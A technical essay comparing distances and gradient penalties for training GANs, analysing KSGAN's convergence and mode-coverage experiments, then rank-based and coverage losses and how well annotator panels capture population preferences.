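Gradient descent needs a distance that has a slope. Arjovsky and colleagues argued for the Wasserstein GAN on the grounds that the distance should fall a little when a small change in the generator's weights moves Q a little closer to P. They proved that the Wasserstein-1 distance changes continuously with the weights whenever the generator's output does, but that the Jensen-Shannon and KL divergences may not.

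The table applies the same test to the KS distance, using three pairs of distributions on the line, with t positive.

| Distance | Point masses at 0 and t | Uniform on [0, 1] and on [t, 1 + t] | Uniform on [0, 1] and n evenly spaced points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein-1 | t | t | 1/(4n) |
| KS | 1 | t, up to a maximum of 1 | 1/(2n) |
| Total variation | 1 | t, up to a maximum of 1 | 1 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.69 | 0.69t, up to a maximum of 0.69 | 0.69 |

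For point masses, the KS distance is as flat as the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For the two intervals, it has a slope until they separate at t = 1, but so do total variation and the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The slope comes from the width of the data. If the intervals had width w, the KS distance would be t/w up to t = w and flat beyond that.

In the last column, the evenly spaced points converge in distribution to the uniform distribution as n grows, meaning that their CDF approaches F_P at every x where F_P has no jump. Only the Wasserstein-1 and KS distances fall to zero. Welfert, Kurri and colleagues (2023) proved in *Addressing GAN Training Instabilities via Tunable Classification Losses* that if one symmetric f-divergence converges to zero, they all do, so replacing the Jensen-Shannon divergence with another of them would not help here.

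If F_P has no jumps, convergence to P in distribution and in KS distance are equivalent. We can show this by cutting the line into k slices that each hold 1/k of P's mass. Once the CDF of Q is within 1/k of F_P at every cut, it is within 2/k everywhere, because neither CDF ever decreases. The argument fails if P has a point mass, because no cut can divide it.

### Thin surfaces

If real images lie near a thin surface, the data have almost no width across it, so the point-mass column is the relevant one.

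*Deconstructing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) gives an example with two normal distributions in the plane, each spread along a line through the origin. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is at its maximum for every nonzero angle between the lines, whereas the Wasserstein distance grows smoothly with the angle. The halfspace distance is 0.5 at every nonzero angle, because a halfspace that begins just above the first line contains none of the first distribution and almost half of the second.

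Curvature helps, because a flat boundary cannot follow a curved surface. If P is uniform on a circle of radius 1 and Q on a circle of radius 1.01 with the same centre, the halfspace distance is only 0.045, and it falls to zero as the radii become equal. But the critic in a Kolmogorov-Smirnov GAN (KSGAN) can also use curved boundaries. If it scores each point by its distance from the centre, it separates the two circles completely, so the KS distance between the scores is 1 whenever the radii differ.

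A flexible critic therefore brings back the flat objective that the Wasserstein GAN was meant to avoid. KSGAN still gets a gradient through the straight-through estimator, but that gradient is proportional to the critic's slope, so whether training settles depends on how that slope changes as Q approaches P.

### The critic's slope near the solution

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, studied this with a game in which each network has a single weight. All of P's mass is at 0, the generator always returns the number θ, and the critic is c(x) = ψx. With the Wasserstein loss, the value of the game is θψ. The generator lowers it and the critic raises it, so with learning rate h the updates are

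$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-h\psi,\qquad \psi\leftarrow\psi+h\theta.$$

The solution is θ = ψ = 0, but training does not reach it. Suppose θ starts at 1 and ψ at 0. The critic's slope rises and pushes the generator towards 0. The slope is steepest when θ reaches 0, so the generator overshoots, and the same happens in reverse. With infinitely small steps, θ² + ψ² stays constant. If both weights update at once, each step multiplies it by 1 + h², so they spiral outwards; if they update alternately, they circle the solution. The classic GAN loss has the same problem.

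The Jacobian of the game describes this behaviour near the solution. It is the matrix of derivatives of the two update directions with respect to the two weights. A small displacement from the solution shrinks if all the eigenvalues have negative real parts and grows if any has a positive real part. Imaginary parts make the displacement rotate. Here the eigenvalues are ±i, so the displacement rotates without shrinking.

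A gradient penalty can add the missing shrinkage. It is zero-centred if it pulls the critic's slope towards 0 and one-centred if it pulls the slope towards 1. Subtracting the zero-centred penalty (γ/2)ψ² from the critic's objective gives

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&-\gamma\end{pmatrix},\qquad \lambda=-\frac{\gamma}{2}\pm\sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4}-1}.$$

Both eigenvalues now have negative real parts for any positive γ, so training converges if it starts near the solution and the learning rate is small enough. At γ = 1 the weights spiral inwards, and at γ = 2 the rotation disappears. A much larger penalty slows training. At γ = 10 one eigenvalue is about −0.1, because the critic is so flat that the generator receives very little gradient.

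The one-centred penalty (γ/2)(|ψ| − 1)², the kind used in the Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty (WGAN-GP), does not work in this game. It keeps the critic's slope close to 1 or −1 even when the generator matches the target exactly. The slope changes sign only after the generator overshoots the target by more than γ, even with a smaller learning rate. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, explains that the generator stops at the target most easily if the critic is flat on real data.

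Mescheder and colleagues extended the positive result to general networks. With a zero-centred penalty on either real or generated samples, training converges from any starting point close enough to the solution, even when the data lie on a thin surface. The theorem assumes that the generator can reproduce P exactly and that the critic can detect any small departure from it. In a remark, Mescheder and colleagues also extended the proof to the Wasserstein loss.

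The negative result is narrower, since one counterexample doesn't prove that WGAN-GP fails in general. The result also assumes a fixed number of critic updates per generator update, and keeping the critic at its optimum might restore convergence. Mescheder and colleagues acknowledged that WGAN-GP often works in practice. They suggested that a richer critic may settle into a bowl shape around the data, which would hold the generator in place without any penalty.

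Huang and colleagues extended the theory to the relativistic pairing loss, which compares the critic's scores for a generated sample and a real one. The pairing doesn't change the result in the one-weight game, because the real sample always scores 0. The weights still circle without a penalty and converge with a zero-centred one. For general networks, Huang and colleagues proved local convergence with a penalty on either real or generated samples.

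Training on Stacked MNIST diverged when the penalty applied only to real samples, which shows how little a local theorem guarantees. Penalty strengths from 0.1 to 100 all failed because the critic's slope exploded on generated samples. Early in training, these samples are far from the real ones, so a penalty on real samples hardly affects the critic near them.

Recent GANs therefore often penalise the critic's gradient on both real and generated samples. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) and *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) both combine this penalty with the relativistic loss. The exact penalty takes a lot of compute because it requires differentiating through a derivative, so both papers use an approximation. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* compares the critic's score for a sample with its score for a slightly noisy copy.

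### The KS loss in the same game

Falkiewicz and colleagues do not analyse their method in this game, but the calculation is short. The real score is 0 and the generated score is ψθ. While the two differ, the largest gap between their CDFs is 1. With the ramp described earlier and scores close together, the gradient with respect to the generated score has a constant size g and the sign of ψθ. Multiplying by the critic's slope ψ gives the update

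$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-h\,g\,|\psi|\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta).$$

The generator now moves towards 0 whichever way the critic slopes. If it overshoots, the next step brings it back, even when the critic's slope has not changed sign. The critic keeps its Wasserstein loss, so we can combine either generator loss with either penalty. The table shows the result for small learning rates.

| Generator's loss | One-centred penalty | Zero-centred penalty |
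|---|---|---|
| Average score, as in a Wasserstein GAN | Keeps swinging past the target | Converges |
| KS distance between scores | Reaches the target, then jumps back and forth across it by about hg | Converges |

The KS loss removes the large swings, and the zero-centred penalty removes the remaining jumps by flattening the critic. But the penalty is enough to stabilise training by itself, even with the Wasserstein loss.

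The KS loss has an advantage in this game because the absolute value makes the generator turn back. The advantage does not come from comparing CDFs, since minimising the absolute difference between the average scores would give the same update with g = 1.

The game also favours the KS loss because its critic gives every point a different score. Suppose instead that the critic's score is 0 at x = 0, peaks at x = 1.5 and returns to 0 at x = 3. A generator at x = 2 can match the real score by moving to x = 3, farther from the target, where it receives no gradient until the critic changes. The calculation also assumes plain gradient steps. Falkiewicz and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which rescales each step by the size of recent gradients, so the jumps may not die out.

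### Basins that trap dropped modes

Training that settles may still settle in the wrong place. Sun, Fang and Schwing (2020), in *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs*, asked whether the loss itself has low points where modes are missing. They considered n distinct real points x₁, …, xₙ and n generated points y₁, …, yₙ that can move freely, with an ideal critic for every arrangement. They call a loss separable if it judges real and generated points in separate terms, as the classic GAN loss does, and compared this with pairing:

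$$\text{separable: }\sup_c\sum_i\big[h_1(c(x_i))+h_2(-c(y_i))\big],\qquad \text{paired: }\sup_c\sum_i h\big(c(x_i)-c(y_i)\big).$$

Two real points and two generated points are enough to show the difference. The first two columns of values come from Sun and colleagues. The last column gives total variation, the largest KS distance any critic can produce between the scores of real and generated points.

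| Position of the generated points | Classic loss | Paired loss | KS, ideal critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One on each real point | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |
| Both on the same real point | −0.477 | −0.347 | 0.5 |
| One on a real point, one elsewhere | −0.347 | −0.347 | 0.5 |
| Neither on a real point | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the generator has collapsed with both its points on x₁, one of them has to cross the space between x₁ and x₂ to cover x₂. Under the classic loss, leaving x₁ raises the value from −0.477 to −0.347, so gradient descent pushes the point back. Under the paired loss, leaving x₁ does not raise the value, and arriving at x₂ lowers it to −0.693.

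With n real and n generated points, a separable loss that meets the assumptions of Sun and colleagues has a bad local minimum wherever every generated point sits on a real one and at least two generated points share a real point. There are nⁿ − n! such arrangements, or almost 10 billion for n = 10. A suitable paired loss has no such minima. The bad minima also appeared when Sun and colleagues trained GANs on synthetic data, and with relatively narrow networks the paired loss worked better than the separable one.

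Their theorems do not cover KSGAN, but the last column is easy to extend. With an ideal critic, the KS distance is the share of real points that have no generated point on them. A surplus point can leave without changing this share, so the KS loss has none of these traps either. (Sun and colleagues list the hinge loss among the separable losses with bad basins. With an ideal critic, however, it equals total variation minus 1, so it violates one of their assumptions and has no such basins.)

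This result is weaker than it may seem, because the KS loss changes only when a generated point lands exactly on a real one or leaves it. Everywhere else the loss is flat and gives no direction for training. That direction has to come from the critic's slope, and KSGAN trains its critic on the Wasserstein loss instead. Pairing doesn't change that loss, since the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. Sun and colleagues left the Wasserstein loss's landscape as an open problem because it also depends on the limit placed on the critic.

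### Penalty and distance change together

KSGAN's penalty is zero-centred and applies to both real and generated samples, the combination that stabilised training for Huang and colleagues. Its weight of β = 1 corresponds to γ = 4 in the one-weight game, more than enough to remove the rotation. KSGAN's Wasserstein baseline was WGAN-GP, whose penalty is one-centred. The two methods train their critics on the same loss and differ mainly in the generator's loss and the penalty, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of either.

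The clearest evidence of stability that Falkiewicz and colleagues report comes from two-dimensional test distributions. KSGAN trained successfully on these with one critic update per generator update, while the classic GAN and WGAN-GP failed to converge on that schedule and needed five. The KS distance could explain the difference, but so could the penalty. In the one-weight game, replacing the one-centred penalty with a zero-centred one makes the Wasserstein loss converge with a single critic update. The game is not conclusive, though, because WGAN-GP also trained well with one critic update on handwritten digits.

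The comparison with the classic GAN has a similar problem. On the two-dimensional distributions, the GAN used spectral normalisation, which limits the critic's slope everywhere but does not drive the slope to zero at the solution.

The penalty may also explain some of the mode coverage. Mescheder and colleagues trained GANs on photographs from 1,000 classes and on high-resolution faces. The generators soon collapsed without a penalty, but a zero-centred penalty on real samples made training stable. In a two-dimensional test in *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026), adding a gradient penalty to a GAN was enough for the generator to reach every mode. On Stacked MNIST, however, the penalties alone left many modes missing until Huang and colleagues also changed the loss. They kept the penalties the same, so they could attribute the improvement to the loss.

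No published ablation does this for KSGAN. Falkiewicz and colleagues describe the penalty as "helpful to stabilize training", but they report no results without it, and their code includes only GAN, WGAN and KSGAN. The most informative experiment to add would be a Wasserstein generator with KSGAN's penalty, trained with one critic update per generator update. If it matched KSGAN, the KS distance would not be needed to explain the stability. Training another generator on the absolute difference in average scores would then show whether any remaining advantage comes from comparing CDFs or just from the absolute value.

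Falkiewicz and colleagues also do not prove that KSGAN converges, even locally. Mescheder and colleagues' theorem does not apply, because it assumes that both players share one value function and that their updates vary smoothly near the solution. KSGAN's players have different losses, and the generator's gradient can change sign abruptly as the scores of generated samples pass those of real ones. A proof would need methods for non-smooth games and would have to include the penalty, since nothing in the KS loss itself flattens the critic.

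## Experiments on mode coverage

KSGAN has no convergence proof, so the claim that it resists mode collapse depends on experiments. Falkiewicz and colleagues compared it with a classic GAN and WGAN-GP on two-dimensional test distributions, handwritten digits and small colour photographs. All three methods used the same network architectures, and each result is an average over five training runs with different random starting weights. KSGAN was trained on the average gap, so the results do not show how well training on the maximum gap, which is the KS distance itself, would have worked.

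### Eight distributions in the plane

The two-dimensional targets are shapes such as spirals, rings and a checkerboard. Falkiewicz and colleagues trained each model on 65,536 points and measured the squared MMD between its samples and new test data. The table shows the squared MMD multiplied by 1,000, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets. For each generator update, they updated KSGAN's critic once and the critics of the other two methods five times.

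| Target | Classic GAN | WGAN-GP | KSGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss roll | 3.37 (1.02) | 0.29 (0.12) | 0.39 (0.10) |
| Circles | 2.98 (1.50) | 0.27 (0.22) | 0.49 (0.24) |
| Rings | 2.00 (1.26) | 0.13 (0.08) | 0.43 (0.16) |
| Moons | 1.41 (0.76) | 0.35 (0.14) | 0.53 (0.19) |
| Eight Gaussians | 3.57 (2.72) | 0.35 (0.25) | 0.32 (0.28) |
| Pinwheel | 1.66 (1.45) | 0.27 (0.18) | 0.40 (0.09) |
| Two spirals | 0.93 (0.82) | 0.27 (0.19) | 0.44 (0.23) |
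| Checkerboard | 1.43 (0.90) | 0.38 (0.30) | 0.86 (0.47) |

WGAN-GP had a lower error than KSGAN on seven of the eight targets, although Falkiewicz and colleagues judged that KSGAN performed about as well. Mean error over all eight targets was 0.29 for WGAN-GP and 0.48 for KSGAN, a difference of about four standard errors. KSGAN used fewer training updates, however. Every generator received 128,000 updates, and the total across both networks was 256,000 for KSGAN and 768,000 for WGAN-GP.

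MMD can also be a poor test of mode coverage. The eight Gaussians are equally likely bumps arranged in a ring, which we can approximate by eight points on a circle. Falkiewicz and colleagues set the kernel width to the median distance between samples, here the distance between points a quarter of the circle apart. A model that drops one point and spreads its mass evenly over the other seven has an error of 7.2 on the table's scale. A model that drops every second point and doubles the mass of the rest has an error of only 0.20, lower than KSGAN or WGAN-GP, because the kernel is so wide that each doubled point makes up for the missing points beside it. The scores alone therefore do not show that either method covered all eight bumps. Falkiewicz and colleagues also published histograms of the samples, which are a better check for an omission of that size.

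### Counting a thousand modes

For handwritten digits, a trained classifier sorted the generated images into modes. All three methods updated the critic once per generator update. Every run of every method produced all ten digits, but the classic GAN produced too many ones. The KL divergence of its digit frequencies from the uniform distribution was 0.60, compared with 0.009 for WGAN-GP and 0.006 for KSGAN.

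On Stacked MNIST, KSGAN and WGAN-GP covered all 1,000 modes in all five runs. The classic GAN covered about 985 modes in each of four runs but only 98 in the other, which failed to converge, so it averaged 808. KSGAN can therefore cover 1,000 modes on a schedule where a classic GAN sometimes collapses. Because WGAN-GP also reached the maximum, this experiment cannot establish that KSGAN covers modes better than WGAN-GP.

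The KL divergence is more informative than the number of modes covered, because one image is enough for a mode to count as covered. A divergence of D from the uniform distribution means that the output is as varied as 1,000·e^(−D) equally likely modes. The table lists this number as the effective number of modes. Its first two rows come from Falkiewicz and colleagues and the rest from Huang and colleagues.

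| Model | Modes covered | KL from uniform | Effective number of modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSGAN | 1,000 | 0.036 | 964 |
| WGAN-GP | 1,000 | 0.034 | 967 |
| WGAN-GP, in the second comparison | 959 | 0.73 | 482 |
| Classic loss, penalties on real and generated samples | 693 | 0.93 | 396 |
| Relativistic loss, same penalties and network | 1,000 | 0.078 | 925 |
| Relativistic loss, same penalties, modern network (R3GAN) | 1,000 | 0.029 | 971 |
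| Adversarial score matching | 1,000 | 1.49 | 225 |

KSGAN and WGAN-GP differ by 0.003 in KL divergence, about half the standard deviation between runs, while the two entries for WGAN-GP differ by 0.70. The choice of network and settings can therefore matter far more than the choice between these two methods, and scores from different papers are weak evidence of which distance is better. The number of modes reached can also be misleading. In the last row, adversarial score matching reached every mode, but its output was only as varied as if it had covered 225 modes with equal probability.

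The fourth and fifth rows are the most useful comparison in the table because they differ only in the loss. The relativistic loss raised the effective number of modes from 396 to 925, but Huang and colleagues reported one result for each loss and no measure of the spread between runs.

The test can measure little further improvement among the best generators. If the evaluation uses 26,000 images, as the PacGAN version did, sampling noise alone gives a perfect generator a KL divergence of about 0.019. A generator can also score perfectly on both measures even if it produces only one image for each combination of digits.

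### Photographs

CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Falkiewicz and colleagues trained on 50,000 of them without using the class labels, again with one critic update per generator update. They measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is the distance between two Gaussians, one fitted to a trained image classifier's features for real images and the other to its features for generated images. A lower FID is better. The score combines quality and variety, so it cannot show which of them a model lacks.

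KSGAN scored 41.2 on average, WGAN-GP 44.3 and the classic GAN 47.9. The difference between KSGAN and WGAN-GP is about one standard error, too small to rank them. Real training images scored 5.8 against the same test images, and Falkiewicz and colleagues acknowledged that all three models failed to approximate the data accurately.

KSGAN's scores also varied least between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.3, compared with 6.6 for WGAN-GP and 10.8 for the classic GAN. With five runs each, the difference from the classic GAN is significant at the 5 per cent level in an F-test, but the difference from WGAN-GP is not. In other experiments, KSGAN varied much less than WGAN-GP on single digits, but slightly more on Stacked MNIST and more on six of the eight two-dimensional targets.

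KSGAN needed less tuning, which may be better evidence of stability. Falkiewicz and colleagues used a penalty weight of 1 for KSGAN in every experiment, but for WGAN-GP they chose a weight of 0.1 for two-dimensional data and 10 for images after preliminary trials.

R3GAN, which Huang and colleagues trained with the relativistic loss, has an FID of 1.96 on CIFAR-10. That is far better than KSGAN's 41.2, but most of the gap probably has nothing to do with the choice of distance. R3GAN received the class labels, used a newer and larger network, and trained with optimised settings. Its score is also lower than the 5.8 that real images received in the KSGAN evaluation, so the two evaluations used different scales and their scores are not directly comparable.

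Huang and colleagues also measured recall, the share of real images that fall within a neighbourhood of some generated image in the classifier's feature space. On CIFAR-10, R3GAN had a recall of 0.57. StyleGAN-XL, another GAN, had a slightly better FID of 1.85 but a recall of only 0.47, so a good FID does not guarantee variety.

Recall can also be used to compare GANs, which produce an image in one step, with diffusion models, which usually build it by removing noise over many steps. On ImageNet photographs at 64 by 64 pixels, recall was 0.59 for R3GAN, 0.48 for the older GAN BigGAN-deep, and about 0.63 for many diffusion models. At 32 by 32 pixels, R3GAN matched a leading diffusion model. A one-step generator can therefore come close to a diffusion model in variety at these small sizes. Huang and colleagues did not test larger ImageNet images or generation from text.

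### Collapse within a mode

A generator can reach every mode and still produce too little variety within each one. *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* calls this many-to-one collapse, because many different noise vectors lead to nearly the same output. In two-dimensional tests with a Gaussian mixture and a ring, it still occurred with the relativistic loss that had covered all 1,000 modes of Stacked MNIST. The only evidence for this is plots of the samples, with no measurements for that loss.

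The paper reports that, on the ring, a GAN trained with the classic loss and a gradient penalty on real samples had a recall of 0.95. Its coverage, the share of real samples with a generated sample close by, was only 0.37. The two measures can differ because the size of each neighbourhood in recall depends on the distances between generated samples. A few scattered samples therefore have large neighbourhoods, which can include many real points. In coverage, the size depends on the distances between real samples, so real points count as uncovered where generated samples are sparse.

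The proposed remedy is an extra loss term for the generator. A second network receives a batch of generated samples and their noise vectors, and learns to match each sample to its vector. The generator is trained to make this matching easy, which requires different vectors to produce distinguishable samples. This differs from the relativistic loss, which pairs real samples with generated ones. On the ring, the new term raised coverage from 0.37 to 0.84 while recall stayed at about 0.94.

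On CIFAR-10 the gain was smaller and depended on the training recipe. Without data augmentation (random changes to the images shown to the critic), the new term raised coverage from 0.64 to 0.73 over three runs and did not change recall. With augmentation and longer training, coverage was 0.78 with or without the new term. Augmentation therefore achieved most of what the new term was meant to do, at least on this dataset.

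### Ranks instead of a critic

An imperfect critic can miss a mode, so one option is to train without a critic. *Training Implicit Generative Models via an Invariant Statistical Loss* (de Frutos, Olmos and colleagues, 2024) does this for one-dimensional data by using ranks. The method draws K samples from the model and one real point y, then counts how many of the samples lie below y. If P = Q, this count, the rank of y, is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to K. The invariant statistical loss (ISL) measures how far the histogram of ranks is from flat.

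Ranks are closely related to the KS distance. For large K, the rank divided by K is close to F_Q(y), the share of the model's mass below y. When y is drawn from P, the KS distance is the largest gap between the CDF of F_Q(y) and the CDF of a uniform distribution. ISL also compares against a uniform distribution, but it uses histogram bins.

A flat histogram for every K implies that P = Q. The rank equals K when all K samples lie below y, so

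$$\Pr(\text{rank}=K)=\mathbb E_{y\sim P}\big[F_Q(y)^K\big]=\frac{1}{K+1}.$$

These averages are the moments of a uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, and the moments determine the distribution on that interval. F_Q(y) is therefore uniform, which is possible only if P and Q are the same. With K fixed, a flat histogram guarantees only that the first K moments match those of the uniform distribution.

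To see how K affects mode coverage, suppose the target has ten equally likely modes on a line and the model drops the fifth. Every real point in the missing mode has 4/9 of the model's mass below it, so these points cluster around one rank. The fullest bin holds only 16 per cent more than its proper share when K = 10, but 3.4 times that share when K = 1,000.

Counts have no useful gradient, so de Frutos and colleagues replaced them with sigmoids and replaced the histogram bins with smooth bumps. They start training with a small K and increase it whenever a statistical test no longer rejects the hypothesis that the histogram is flat.

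They trained on 1,000 examples from each of several one-dimensional targets and reported the KS distance between model and target. For a normal distribution, the distance was 0.0085 with ISL and 0.015 with a classic GAN. But ISL no longer had this advantage in a later experiment with ten runs per method, reported in *Explicit Density Approximation for Neural Implicit Samplers Using a Bernstein-Based Convex Divergence* (de Frutos, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025). The table shows four of the seven targets from that later experiment.

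| Target | Dual ISL | ISL | Classic GAN | Wasserstein GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Cauchy | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.052 | 0.114 |
| Three Gaussians | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.050 |
| Gaussian and heavy-tailed Pareto | 0.170 | 0.171 | 0.190 | 0.216 | 0.173 |

A random sample of 1,000 points has an average KS distance of about 0.027 from the distribution it was drawn from, so differences of a few thousandths on the easy targets mean little. On the three Gaussians, the rank losses did better on average than the other methods. No method learned the last target well.

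Dual ISL, the new method in the 2025 paper, swaps the roles of P and Q by ranking one generated sample among K real ones. The expected height of each histogram bin is then an average over Q, which makes the loss convex in the model's density, as are total variation, Wasserstein-1 and both KL divergences. None of these losses is convex in the weights of a neural network, which training adjusts. In the ten-run experiment, dual ISL and ISL scored about the same on most targets.

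For data with several dimensions, de Frutos, Vázquez and colleagues (2024), in *Robust training of implicit generative models for multivariate and heavy-tailed distributions*, projected the samples onto random lines and averaged the rank losses. They used ten lines and K = 10 on three two-dimensional targets. The estimated KL divergences were:

| Target | Classic GAN | Wasserstein GAN | ISL | ISL, then GAN |
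|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two moons | 1.23 | 1.02 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Circle of Gaussians | 2.24 | 2.38 | 1.61 | 0.46 |
| Two rings | 1.46 | 2.74 | 0.56 | 0.38 |

ISL covered the targets better than either GAN but sometimes produced spurious samples between modes. A larger K reduced this problem. The best results came from training first with ISL, to reach all the modes, and then with a GAN, whose critic was useful mainly for improving quality by removing the samples between modes.

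### Coverage that is correct only on average

Many generators are conditional, meaning that they should sample from a distribution that depends on an input. For example, given an indirect and noisy measurement y from a medical scanner, a generator should produce the range of images θ that could have caused it. The correct distribution is the posterior, the distribution of θ given y. A dataset usually contains only one true θ for each y, so one cannot directly compare the generator's distribution with the posterior at a single y.

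A common check is to find, for each y, the highest-density region that holds 68 per cent of the model's mass, and count how often the true θ falls inside it. For a correct model, this rate equals the chosen level, whether 68 per cent or any other, but a wrong model can pass the check too.

Suppose θ is a standard normal variable and y is θ plus independent standard normal noise. The posterior is normal with mean y/2 and variance 1/2. A model that ignores y and always returns the standard normal distribution still passes a coverage test averaged over all inputs, because its 68 per cent region, the interval from −1 to 1, contains 68 per cent of all true values. The interval contains the true value 84 per cent of the time at y = 0 and only 50 per cent at y = 2, but errors at different inputs cancel in the average.

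There is a whole family of wrong models that pass. A model with mean wy has correct average coverage at every level if its variance is

$$\tfrac12+2\big(\tfrac12-w\big)^2,$$

because this is the actual variance of θ − wy. Only w = 1/2 gives the posterior. Every other value of w gives the wrong mean and hides the error with a wider distribution.

Checking each input separately would remove the cancellation, but highest-density regions would still not be sufficient. As in Polonik's example, a standard normal model passes the check even when the true distribution is half-normal.

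Remy, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss*, designed a loss, TARP-CvM, that addresses both problems. A rule ψ assigns a reference point ψ(y) to each input. The loss then takes the share of the model's samples that lie closer to this point than the true θ does. This is the rank idea again, with distance from a chosen point in place of order on a line. For a correct model the share is uniform at every input, so its CDF, F_ψ(α), equals α. The loss averages the squared gap over many rules:

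$$\mathbb E_{\psi}\int_0^1\big(F_\psi(\alpha)-\alpha\big)^2\,d\alpha.$$

One rule is not enough, because its errors can cancel between inputs. Remy and colleagues give an example with two equally likely inputs. At α = 0.5, one rule has coverage 0.7 at the first input and 0.3 at the second, and another has 0.6 and 0.4, so both average 0.5. Using the first rule at the first input and the second rule at the second gives (0.7 + 0.4)/2 = 0.55, which reveals the error.

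They therefore split the inputs with random flat boundaries and use different reference points on each side. They proved that, for continuous positive densities, the loss is zero only if the model equals the posterior at almost every input. The result requires that the reference points can come arbitrarily close to any θ and that every flat split can occur. The loss also has to square the gap for each rule before averaging, because averaging the coverage over rules first would let the errors cancel again.

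In a test with eight unknowns and fewer than eight measurements, Remy and colleagues trained one model on highest-density coverage and another on TARP-CvM. The first learned a biased and overly wide posterior while the second recovered the correct one, although the two models' errors in highest-density coverage were indistinguishable.

The harder tests were three imaging problems: inverse scattering, magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and fluid flow. Remy and colleagues started from trained diffusion models and added one of three extra losses: the energy score, whose average equals the squared energy distance plus a constant; a version of it that scores each pixel separately; and TARP-CvM. They also used an independent measure, Mira, which is 2/3 for a correct model and lower for an overconfident one, whose samples vary too little. The original models scored between 0.51 and 0.61, and further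 ordinary training did not help.

TARP-CvM was the only addition that brought Mira into the range expected of a correct model on all three problems. On inverse scattering, Mira was 0.68 with TARP-CvM, 0.53 with the energy score and 0.57 with the pixel version. The energy score left the models overconfident on two of the three problems even though its only minimum is the correct posterior, so having the right minimum did not ensure that training reached it.

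With TARP-CvM, the average gap between actual and stated coverage on inverse scattering was still 0.28, out of a possible 0.5. On MRI, the energy score had a smaller coverage gap than TARP-CvM. The improvement on MRI also depended on the number of denoising steps. Remy and colleagues trained with 20 steps, and when they sampled with 100 or 500, the model was more overconfident than one trained without the extra loss.

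On four low-dimensional simulation problems, each with three training-set sizes, TARP-CvM performed about as well as the 2023 coverage loss by Falkiewicz, Takeishi and colleagues, which needs the model's density. But ordinary training already produced nearly calibrated models on these problems, so neither loss could improve calibration much.

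## What recorded judgements reveal about a population

A generator trained on photographs is meant to match the distribution they came from. The target is harder to define for human opinion, because the same recorded judgements can stand for three different targets. The simplest is the judgement distribution for one question, meaning the shares of a population that would give each answer. A broader target covers many questions and may include how each person's answers are related. The most ambitious is the distribution of whole preference orderings, meaning the share of people who would rank all the options in each possible order.

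What counts as a mode depends on the target. For a single question, a mode is an answer that many people give. For several questions together, it is a combination of answers that many people share, and for orderings, it is a ranking that many people hold.

### One question

Suppose people compare outputs A and B, a share p prefers A, and a model predicts that this share is q. The two cumulative distribution functions differ only at the first answer, so the KS distance is |p − q|. The total variation distance has the same value, and so does the Wasserstein-1 distance if the answers are coded as 0 and 1. Covering both modes here means predicting the minority's share. If 20 per cent prefer B and the model predicts that nobody does, all three distances are 0.2.

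The distances separate once people give ratings. The table shows a divided population and three models of it.

| Ratings from | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | KS | Total variation | Wasserstein-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | | | |
| Model that always answers 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.8 |
| Model of the favourable camp only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.8 |
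| Model with an even spread | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.6 |

The model that always answers 3 predicts the average rating perfectly, but nobody in the population gave that answer. The next model reproduces one camp and omits the other. The two models are equally far from the population in KS distance and in Wasserstein-1 distance, and only total variation distinguishes them. A small KS distance would rule out both failures, because the earlier bound for intervals on a line also limits the error in each answer's share.

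Market researchers already use the distance this way. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) asked language models to play consumers and say how likely they were to buy each of 57 personal care products. Between 150 and 400 real people had rated each product from 1 to 5. When GPT-4o had to reply with a number, it nearly always chose 3, whereas most people chose 4 or 5. The KS distance between the model's ratings and people's ratings averaged 0.74. It fell to 0.12 when GPT-4o wrote a short statement instead and a second model compared the statement with a reference sentence for each rating. Sampling noise alone would produce an average of at most 0.07 with 150 people, so it doesn't explain all of the remaining distance.

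### Few annotators per question

Preference data rarely comes from surveys with hundreds of respondents. The sampling inequality from the discussion of missing modes gives a 95 per cent margin of 1.36/√n for n annotators, whether they choose between two outputs or rate one.

| Annotators | Margin of error | Chance that a 20 per cent minority has no one among them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.61 | 33% |
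| 25 | 0.27 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 0.14 | below one in a billion |

The inequality is cautious, since the usual margin of two standard errors is 0.08 for a 20 per cent minority and 100 annotators. But *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) lists average panels of 4 people for MultiPref and 3.5 for HelpSteer2, two public datasets of judgements on language models' answers, and 7.6 for a dataset of summaries. These panels are too small to confirm a model's prediction for any single question.

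A model can still learn the right shares from small panels if it sees many similar questions, provided that the loss suits the data. Let p be the true share, p̂ the share among n annotators and q the prediction. For the squared gap,

$$\mathbb E\big[(q-\hat p)^2\big]=(q-p)^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

Halpern and colleagues point out that the noise adds a constant that no model can remove. The best prediction is still q = p. With four annotators and an evenly split population, a perfect model would appear to be off by about 0.25 on a typical question.

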